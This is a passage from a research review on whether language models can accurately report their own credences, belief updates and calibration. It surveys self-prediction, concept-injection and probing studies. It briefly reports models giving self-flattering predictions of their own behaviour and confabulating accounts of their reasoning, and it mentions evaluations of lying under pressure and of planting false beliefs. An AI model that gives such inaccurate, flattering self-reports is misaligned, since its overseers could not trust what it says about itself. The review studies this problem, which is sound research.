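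DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average skill, at 0.147. Even this low figure may overstate how well a model forecasts changes in its answers. In two of the nine tasks, the model has to predict the text of its output or write an edit that would change its answer. The dummy predictor scores zero on both by definition, so any success counts as skill. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average skill of 0.108 over all nine tasks, but −0.013 without those two. The open models Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B also have negative averages when those tasks are excluded.

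Frontier models also mispredicted their own answers on simple problems. In one school arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so their combined weight is 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset was 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. But when shown both versions of the problem in a separate query, both models said their answer would stay the same because they would rely on the stated relationship between the two weights.

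Claude Opus 4.7 made the same forecast, which was scored as correct because the model answered 622 in only three of ten runs. This counts as no change on the yes-or-no question, although the note had raised the probability of 622 from about 0 to 0.3.

It is less clear that GPT-5.5 and Gemini changed their beliefs about Alex. In the sample runs that Zeng and colleagues publish, both models noticed that the note contradicted the arithmetic, then decided that the question was about the recorded figure. They may have changed only their interpretation of the question. Their forecasts were wrong either way. Both models had worked out the right answer and assumed they would give it.

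Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about code. When asked for a function that finds the largest element of a list, it used an explicit loop in two of five attempts. When the researchers added an instruction to include three helper variables with names that resembled parts of a loop, it used a loop in all five. Opus had predicted no change, reasoning that the instruction didn't require a loop.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to train this ability with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. They took prompts from about 100 datasets, had a helper model propose edits, and recorded whether each edit changed the answer of the model to be trained. They used these outcomes as the correct forecasts and to build the other tasks. The model received a reward for accuracy and a bonus for replying in a machine-readable format. The table shows skill before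 and after training on a mixture of all the tasks.

| Model | Average over nine tasks | "Will your answer change?" | "How likely is a change?" | Share of gain in raw score from better reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 to 0.092 | −0.107 to −0.003 | −0.110 to −0.015 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 to 0.120 | −0.068 to −0.089 | −0.069 to −0.073 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 to 0.127 | 0.082 to −0.027 | −0.048 to −0.040 | 38 |

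All three averages rose, but much of the gain for Llama and GPT-OSS came from correctly formatted replies, because unreadable replies receive the worst possible score. After this training, no model beat the dummy predictor on the two forecasting tasks, and GPT-OSS lost its small initial advantage. Training a model on only one forecasting task and testing it on that task did little better, with a highest skill of 0.013. The training improved the models' answers to questions about themselves overall, but it did not make their forecasts of their own changes useful.

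### Reports that fit any model

A model's report may be more accurate than a constant prediction and still not be about that model in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked for this by asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and by using other models' answers. They ran nine behavioural evaluations on six small and medium-sized models and on three frontier models, which they tested with and without reasoning.

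One evaluation tests something close to a belief update. A user pushes back against a correct answer, and the researchers record how often the model abandons that answer in each of many academic subjects. The model predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. The other evaluations use the same method for behaviour such as lying under pressure or breaking a company's policy.

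| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation, all nine evaluations | Correlation, push-back evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 | 0.43 |
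| Other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Blandfort and Pawar found that seeing the test questions helped the models, but being asked about themselves did not. Each model's answers correlated with its own measured behaviour at 0.27 and with that of the other models at 0.25. Models that saw their own measured rates in other situations showed no special self-knowledge either. They reached a correlation of 0.19, while a separate model with the same record reached 0.28.

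These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing specific to itself to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation is specific to one model. The share is about 4 per cent in the evaluation of which subjects a model finds hard, and up to about 97 per cent for policy breaches by models acting as agents. The share for push-back is between these. They also estimate the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measured rates. When models could see the exact questions, the median self-prediction reached 27 per cent of that limit.

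A small part of the signal may be specific to the model. After the researchers controlled for other models' behaviour, self-predictions made with the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the measured rates, and 0.21 in the push-back evaluation. But the researchers had not planned to break the results down by evaluation, and a model could produce these correlations by interpreting the questions better than the other models did, even if it had no information about itself.

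Asking about the model itself did consistently make the predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that worked from a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to push-back 0 per cent of the time on every subject. A model's assurance that an argument would not change its answer is therefore weak evidence. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest improvement.

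Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5, far above the 0.04 for self-reports here. The difference may come from what the models had to describe. Macbeth's weights applied to one narrow kind of decision, and the model could consider such a decision while it reported them. A rate of giving in to pushback depends on behaviour across many separate conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the network can represent a feature of its response to one prompt while processing that prompt, but that no single run represents a rate across many prompts.

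They also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Anyone who trains a model to report its updates should therefore measure its beliefs again afterwards. The problem may be smaller when the training is light. Zeng and colleagues updated their correct answers during training as the model changed, and found no significant difference in performance.

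### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train models to describe how fine-tuning has changed them. They fine-tune versions of a model in known ways and use these to train an adapter, a small add-on to the network. When they attach the adapter to another compatible fine-tuned version, that model describes its own changes in words. They demonstrate this on hidden behaviours and on knowledge acquired in fine-tuning.

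*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the task formally. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the original model and θᵢ for those of a fine-tuned version, the change is

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Each training example consists of a fine-tuned model, a question about the behavioural change that τᵢ produces, and the correct answer. The test is whether the same adapter produces a faithful description for a fine-tuned model outside the training set.

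This is closer to a retrospective report of an update than anything in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments, because the correct answer concerns the difference between two models. But the answers are descriptions, such as a summary of a new behaviour, and a description can get the direction of a change right without giving its size. To fill in a table like the one for the newsletter, researchers would have to ask how much the model's credence in a named proposition had changed and use measured changes as the correct answers. A good result would also show only that the fine-tuned model could describe its change with the adapter's help, not that it could do so alone.

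### Recalling an earlier credence

A model that reports a change from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a claim about its earlier credence as well as its current one. Few studies directly test whether models can recall a credence from before an update. The closest test is one of Zeng and colleagues' nine tasks, in which a model first solves a problem and states its confidence from 0 to 1. In a separate query, the researchers ask it to recall that confidence without solving the problem again.

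The three open models did worse at this than a dummy predictor that always gave their average confidence. Skill was −0.261 for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.081 for Qwen3-8B and −0.222 for GPT-OSS-20B. It was still negative after training on the mixture of tasks, at −0.097, −0.056 and −0.034. However, no update takes place between the two queries, and the earlier number is a reported credence rather than a measured one. The task therefore shows that these models are poor at reconstructing what they said about a problem, but not whether a model can recover a measured credence that it no longer has.

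A direct test would be to measure a model's credence in many propositions, fine-tune the model, and then ask it in a fresh conversation what probability it would have given before the training. The model could give a plausible answer without any knowledge of its past. It might repeat its present credence, so that every reported change would be zero, or it might guess a figure typical of models in general, such as 0.5 for whether a museum is closed today. The test is therefore most informative for propositions on which the model's old credence differed both from its new one and from the credences of similar models.

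Recall should be easier when the update came from a text in the context, because the weights haven't changed. The model could in principle answer as if the text were absent, and researchers can check its answer by asking the original question in a conversation without the text. After fine-tuning, they can make that check only if they kept a copy of the old model or measured its credences before training.

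## Finding out what an accurate report rests on

A model that accurately reports how a text changed its beliefs may have guessed how such texts affect most models, or repeated something it learned about itself in training. How it produced the report matters because its later reports may be impossible to check. A guess based on most models fails when this model reacts unusually, and a learned self-description fails once the behaviour it describes has changed.

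### Five routes to the same report

One way for a model to report its belief updates accurately is to rely on general knowledge of how models, or people, behave. It needs no information about itself to predict that an empty car park will raise its credence that the museum is closed. This knowledge survives fine-tuning, but it describes a typical model and doesn't reveal what the fine-tuning was. When the update comes from new text in the context, the report will be right whenever the model reacts as most models would. Knowledge of people is less reliable. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and, when explaining how, claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it had no means of doing.

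Training may also leave a model with a stored self-description, such as "I am cautious about money". This description can become outdated, because fine-tuning can change a model's choices without changing what it says about them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, saw this lag when they repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models and characters with random preferences. Before fine-tuning, reports and choices agreed moderately well, probably because common sense guided both. Partway through the fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report.

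New text in the context doesn't alter a stored self-description either, so the description is out of date as soon as the text changes the belief. An outdated description could still be useful, because it may correctly report the old credence, which is otherwise hard to recover after fine-tuning.

A model can also read its answers from before and after an update and calculate the difference, as anyone reading the conversation could. This works for both kinds of update, provided that the conversation contains both answers. A model that reasons before it replies can produce new answers and read those, but they reveal only its present credence, not its former one. This may explain why the 32-billion-parameter model's reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training when Atkinson and colleagues let it reason, though they tried this on only one training run.

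Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might simulate its own behavior internally, computing the answer it would give and then some property of that answer before it produces a word. Because the simulation runs on the current weights, it should reflect any change made by fine-tuning, but it can't recover the answer that the old weights would have given. When the update comes from text in the context instead, the model could simulate both the old and new answers if it managed to ignore the new text when simulating the old one.

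Finally, part of the network might monitor an internal state, such as how strongly the network represents the museum as closed, and pass the result to the report. After fine-tuning, only the present state exists, and the training may have altered the monitor too. Monitoring is better suited to updates from the context, because in a standard language model later text doesn't change the activations already computed for earlier text. If the network already had a state representing whether the museum was closed before it reached the sentence about the car park, it could in principle compare that state with its present one.

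| Route | After fine-tuning (argument) | After new text in the context (argument) | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Right only if the change is typical of models | Right if the model reacts as most models do | On giving in to push-back, outside predictors match or beat self-prediction |
| Stored self-description | Goes stale if only behaviour is retrained | Out of date once the text changes the belief | Reports lagged behind retrained choices, then caught up in a large model |
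| Reading earlier output | Works only with answers from before and after | Works while both answers are in the conversation | Tested for temperature, where the style of the text misled models |
| Simulating one's answer | Gives the new credence but not the old one | Could give both, if the model can ignore the text | Predictions partly followed retrained behaviour; forecasts of changed answers were poor |
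| Monitoring an internal state | Shows the present state, if the monitor still works | Could compare earlier and later states | Models sometimes notice planted concepts; no test of changes in credence |

### Comparing a model with an outsider

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, for example, what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be, without letting it write the reply or reason first. They fine-tuned both Llama and GPT-4o on the correct answers to many such questions about Llama. On sets of prompts that neither had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama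 scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A stored self-description would have favoured the old behaviour, so this result fits simulation better. The models also failed on questions about long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This fits simulation too, because a network can hardly work out a whole story before its first word.

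The advantage disappeared in the task closest to a belief update, which was predicting whether Llama would switch its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, so both models had learned something useful about Llama's reactions, but GPT-4o could learn it as well as Llama could.

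Llama may also predict itself better than GPT-4o does because the two models are so different, in which case a close relative of Llama might do as well as Llama itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this with 21 open models, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. The study used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, and measured each model's preference both from the probabilities it gave the two sentences and from its answers when asked about them. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

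Song and colleagues found that the more alike two models were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and that being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. The match between two models differed significantly from a model's match with itself only when the two were unrelated. This result and Binder and colleagues' can both be right, because Binder and colleagues found little self-knowledge until they trained models in self-prediction, and Song and colleagues did no such training. But Binder and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much of Llama's advantage in predicting itself would remain against a near twin.

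The same doubt applies to *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which compared models without fine-tuning them. The tasks included predicting a particular word of a model's own reply and identifying which of several similar prompts had produced that reply. On average, models scored better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021). The other models were not nearly identical to the model in question, so their lower similarity to it could explain some or all of the gap.

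In one of their experiments, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what probabilities it would give to the two options in a moral dilemma after it had reasoned. Its predictions were closer to those later probabilities than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour, but their own analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests another possible explanation. Asking that model for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, which they conjecture produced a more careful analysis. GPT-5.2 may likewise have predicted its later probabilities better because it analysed the dilemma more carefully.

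A near twin is easy to make for studying belief updates. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same documents in a different order, then select the propositions for which the copies end up with different credences, say 0.9 and 0.6. If each copy's reports match its own credences better than they match the other copy's, general knowledge can't be the reason, since the copies share it.

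### Taking away the clues

A model may also infer an internal state from its input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tests for this by giving only the input to a simple classifier. One of its cases resembles a belief update and comes from an earlier study, in which researchers gave models evidence against facts they knew, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strong the original and planted beliefs were inside the network, sorted each measurement into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level after seeing some examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time about the original belief and 54 per cent about the planted one. A classifier that saw only the network's initial codes for the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50 and 55 per cent of the time.

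The classifier's input didn't include the contradictory evidence, so it can't have worked out how the model resolved the conflict. It probably relied on something like how common the names are, and the model could have done the same. The model's success is therefore no evidence that it had access to its beliefs, although it may have had such access.

In a second case, earlier researchers had labelled descriptions of actions according to the activations the descriptions produced in Llama 3.1 8B. The model could learn to predict the labels from examples, but so could a classifier that saw only the initial codes for the words. In a related test, the labels came from a direction in the network unrelated to the text's meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

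*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* varied the clue and the internal setting separately. It asked four GPT and Gemini models for a factual or a "crazy" sentence at a range of temperatures, then asked whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

A similar control would suit belief updates. Researchers could pair a vehement text that hardly changes the model's credence with a dull one that changes it a lot. If the model reports a larger change for the vehement text, its report is based on the text rather than on the actual change in its credence.

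### Planting a state and asking the model to notice

Researchers can remove the clues altogether by changing a model's activations directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they add a pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters. They tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it notices one and what it is about. In control trials, they inject nothing. When Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it wasn't inferring the injection from its own output.

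*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the success rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20 per cent, with almost no false positives. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), there were none in one hundred control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model says "yes" in 20 per cent of those. A "yes" then makes an injection at least

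0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 87 per cent

likely. A "no" leaves the chance at about 0.80 / (0.80 + 1.00) ≈ 44 per cent, scarcely below the original 50. If models noticed changes in their own beliefs equally well, a report that a belief had changed would be informative, and a report that nothing had changed would be almost worthless.

A correct "yes" may not show that a model detected an injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites evidence that an injection can make a model more inclined to answer "yes" in general. Control trials without an injection can't reveal this bias, so researchers would have to ask an unrelated question under the same injection. Models also detect injections far more reliably than they identify the injected concept, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that they detect an anomaly without identifying its content. Other details in a correct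 answer may also be invented. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* warns that when a model calls an injected thought "overly intense", it may be elaborating on a cue in the prompt.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* tests whether models can tell an injected thought from an unusual prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. The researchers then added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, with no change to its activations. Both models often reported these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The paper concludes that the models may be detecting that something is odd, rather than detecting changes in their activations specifically.

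Training improves both detection and naming. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes fine-tuned models that detected injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and named 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not trained on, with no false positives. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) proposes a finer test for models that take images. The model must name the main object in the picture, say whether a thought was injected, and name the thought. An injected "airplane" counts as a clean success only if the model reports it as a thought and doesn't also claim to see an airplane. A model faces a similar task when it reports a belief update and has to separate what it read from how its own credence changed.

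An ordinary belief update may be harder to notice than an injection because it doesn't push the network into an abnormal state. This is especially true of fine-tuning, which makes the new state the normal one. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a moderate overlap between the components that report artificial disturbances and those that report signals arising within the network, which is some evidence that the same machinery handles both.

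In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied states that arise in conversation. After each of ten turns, they asked a small Llama model to rate a state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9, and compared the rating with a measurement of the corresponding direction in its activations. The model's most probable digit hardly varied, but the probability-weighted average of all ten digits correlated with the internal measurement at between 0.40 and 0.76. Pushing the activations along that direction moved the ratings the same way, so the state affects the report. It is less clear whether the model observes the state, since pushing the activations towards happiness might directly make cheerful answers more probable. A study of reported credences should also use the whole distribution over possible figures, because a model whose top answer is always 0.9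 may still be shifting probability towards 0.8.

### Looking for a shared cause

Researchers with access to the network can check whether the belief and the report have the same source. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on top of the early stage of their Qwen model, which reported inaccurately, and another on top of the late stage, which reported accurately. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the late stage described their choices accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting.

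The two patterns of contribution were more alike in the accurate reporters, who averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same), than in the inaccurate ones, who averaged 0.08. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.16 to 0.36. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of the network's 64 layers in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group. The location seems to matter in itself. When Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, its reports were much more accurate than when they also trained the later layers.

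This suggests how a stored self-description could stay current. If choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, retraining it should change both. The test also works without anyone reading the reports, which would help where nobody can check them. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can't certify a single model. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right for reasons unconnected with its choices. The preferences in this experiment were also simple weighted sums, and whether credences in ordinary propositions produce a similar pattern is still an open question.

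### A causal link or privileged access

Researchers who disagree about whether some of these results show introspection often define it differently. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* counts a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. The account of the elephant poem doesn't meet this definition, since it most likely imitates what human writers say. A correct report of temperature counts as introspective because the setting affects the text from which the model infers the temperature. The definition fits theories that people know their own minds in much the same way as they know other people's.

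*Privileged Self-Access Matters* replies with an example in which someone takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever indirectly caused the report, but this isn't introspection in any ordinary sense, and anyone in the room could have said the same. If self-reports are to replace an outside evaluator, they have to provide something the evaluator couldn't get as easily.

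*Can LLMs Introspect?* also requires the network to represent its own states as such, and finds that even Binder and colleagues' results don't establish this. But a report can be trustworthy without meeting that requirement, as the paper's own example shows. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold could be highly reliable, though it doesn't represent those states as such.

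Whether a report can be trusted depends more on a robust causal link between the credence and the report than on privileged access. The report should change when the credence changes and stay the same when only something else does. By this standard, the sleeper with the thermometer should be believed, but models' reports of their sampling temperature should not, because asking for a crazy sentence is enough to change them. Privileged access does not guarantee reliability either. The Claude models in the injection experiment had it by design and still missed about four injections in five.

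Privileged access matters most when developers have fine-tuned a model and kept neither the old version nor any earlier measurements. An outsider can then only guess how the model's beliefs changed, based on the training data and how other models behave. The model's own report is more informative than that guess only if it draws on something the outsider lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Even where it exists, it would reveal only the model's present credence, unless training had left some trace of the former one.

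## Testing and training the calibration of stated credences

Anyone who knows the right answers can test the calibration of a model's reports of its present credences, even without access to the network or hundreds of samples of each answer. If the reports are well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the claims the model puts at 0.9 should turn out true. Reports of changes in credence can't be tested this way, because knowing whether a claim is true, such as whether a museum was closed, doesn't show whether the model's credence in it moved by 0.4. An evaluator therefore has to test the reports from before and after an update separately.

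### Scoring stated probabilities

The evaluator asks many questions with known answers and has the model state the probability that each of its answers is right. The evaluator then groups the answers by stated probability, often into ten bands of equal width, and compares the average stated probability in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

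ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average stated probability|

The Brier score needs no groups, because it averages the squared errors of the individual answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states a credence of 0.9 every time and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one group, with a gap of 0.20 between credence and accuracy. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If the model had stated 0.7 every time, the gap would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Its reports would then be perfectly calibrated, but they would not help anyone decide which answers to double-check, because right and wrong answers would have the same credence.

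The AUROC measures how well a model's stated probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that states the same probability for every answer scores 0.5, and one that gives every right answer a higher probability than any wrong answer scores 1.

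| Reports on the same 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for 60 answers (54 right), 0.4 for 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The Brier score combines calibration with the separation of likelier answers from less likely ones. With 70 per cent of answers right, it starts from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Miscalibration adds to this (0.20² = 0.04 in the first row), and separation subtracts from it (0.06 in the last row). A correction applied afterwards can remove the penalty for miscalibration but can hardly improve the separation. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a two-parameter correction to labelled examples for seven models. It cut the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 in the four models without special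 training and by 0.001 to 0.007 in the three trained ones, and the ranking of answers barely changed. Most of the untrained models' deficit therefore came from the scale of their probabilities.

Small groups of answers inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model states 0.7 for each of ten answers, it will often get six or eight right, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between the stated credence and the fraction correct.

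### Calibrated but unfaithful, faithful but uncalibrated

A faithful report matches the model's measured credence, whatever the truth turns out to be. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) scores this as

F = 1 − average of |reported credence − measured credence|

Suppose the model's credence in the example above, measured by repeated sampling, is 0.9 for every answer. Reporting 0.9 gives a faithfulness score of 1 and an ECE of 0.20, while reporting 0.7 reduces the ECE to zero but also reduces the faithfulness score to 0.8.

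A model that is sure of nearly everything can score well on a simple average by always stating 0.95. The paper therefore also uses a version that accounts for the level of measured credence, under which a constant report scores about 0.5. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) applies the same formula to hedging language by rating how decisive each sentence sounds.

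If a model's reports are perfectly faithful, they are as well calibrated as its measured credences. A poor calibration score can therefore mean that the model's credences are wrong, that its reports differ from them, or both. For example, Slocum and colleagues instilled a false belief about baking at 450 °F, and a faithful report of that belief would lower the model's score on a calibration test.

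### What stated confidence tracks

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They used six open models and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For each question, they showed the model each of the four options in turn, either as its own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked how confident it was that the option was correct.

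The models were more confident in an option when it appeared as their own reply. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they offered a scale from "very low" to "very high". For percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points in Qwen3 30B. Three of every four options were wrong, so the models would not have chosen many of these answers themselves, but the answers' position in the conversation was enough to raise the reported credence.

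Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's text when asking for its confidence. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they asked. But lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence generally reduces its ECE, so the improvement doesn't show that the models judged the answers better.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Eight models answered questions from up to four benchmarks and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to sending it to a fictitious user or replaced it with "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

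Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and answer format, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence reflected only evidence about correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict that choice well, but whether its answer is right also depends on things the model doesn't know. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If stated confidence contained only evidence about correctness, the remainder should have been noise. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64), but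 it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

This argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness, which is less plausible for models that reason before answering. For those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons.

Credence can be measured from choices or from token probabilities, and these results suggest that a report could be faithful by one measure but not the other. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after an answer predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. The activations therefore reflected the model's readiness to stand by its answer before it was asked to choose.

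### Signals that stay inside the network

A model's activations can also contain more information than its report. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5 per cent right. Its stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 compared with 0.20, and the two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

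When shown its own answers and asked whether each was correct, the model endorsed 98 per cent of the right ones and 68 per cent of the wrong ones. A probe at the line break after the answer predicted which wrong answers the model would judge incorrect with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from outward signals, including stated confidence. The probe predicts the model's verdict on its answer, so a high score doesn't mean that it detects falsehood equally well. It was much worse at predicting which of the model's attempted corrections would succeed (0.614), though the outward signals did no better than chance.

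Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from activations recorded before the answer began. In a base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with that share at 0.80 after they grouped the shares into bands. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the network, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical.

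The model's calibration was worse when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. In a separate analysis, the directions for accuracy and confidence had a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model gave only a rating, but as low as −0.63 when it did both. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it.

Miao and Ungar trained their accuracy probe on an answer key, so it may have picked up features that mark a question as difficult, which the network represents but does not use to judge its own chances of answering correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires evidence that changing this signal changes what the model does. Miao and Ungar intervened on the direction for stated confidence, so they did not test whether the accuracy signal meets this condition.

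### What further training does to calibration

Models are often well calibrated after pre-training, but the post-training that turns them into assistants tends to worsen their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of their six models, using the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters. On average, instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies, raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the ECE by 0.131. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 0.027 to the ECE. With both changes, the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B.

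A model's calibration can worsen without its reports of its own uncertainty becoming less faithful. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B with the uncertainty in its answers from a separate run. The two agreed better than chance in the pre-trained model, and agreement improved with instruction tuning and again with further fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened the same model's calibration.

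Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does not reward a model for lowering its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence rose during training, and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on small models and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness. Rewards based on the Brier score generally produced well-calibrated models.

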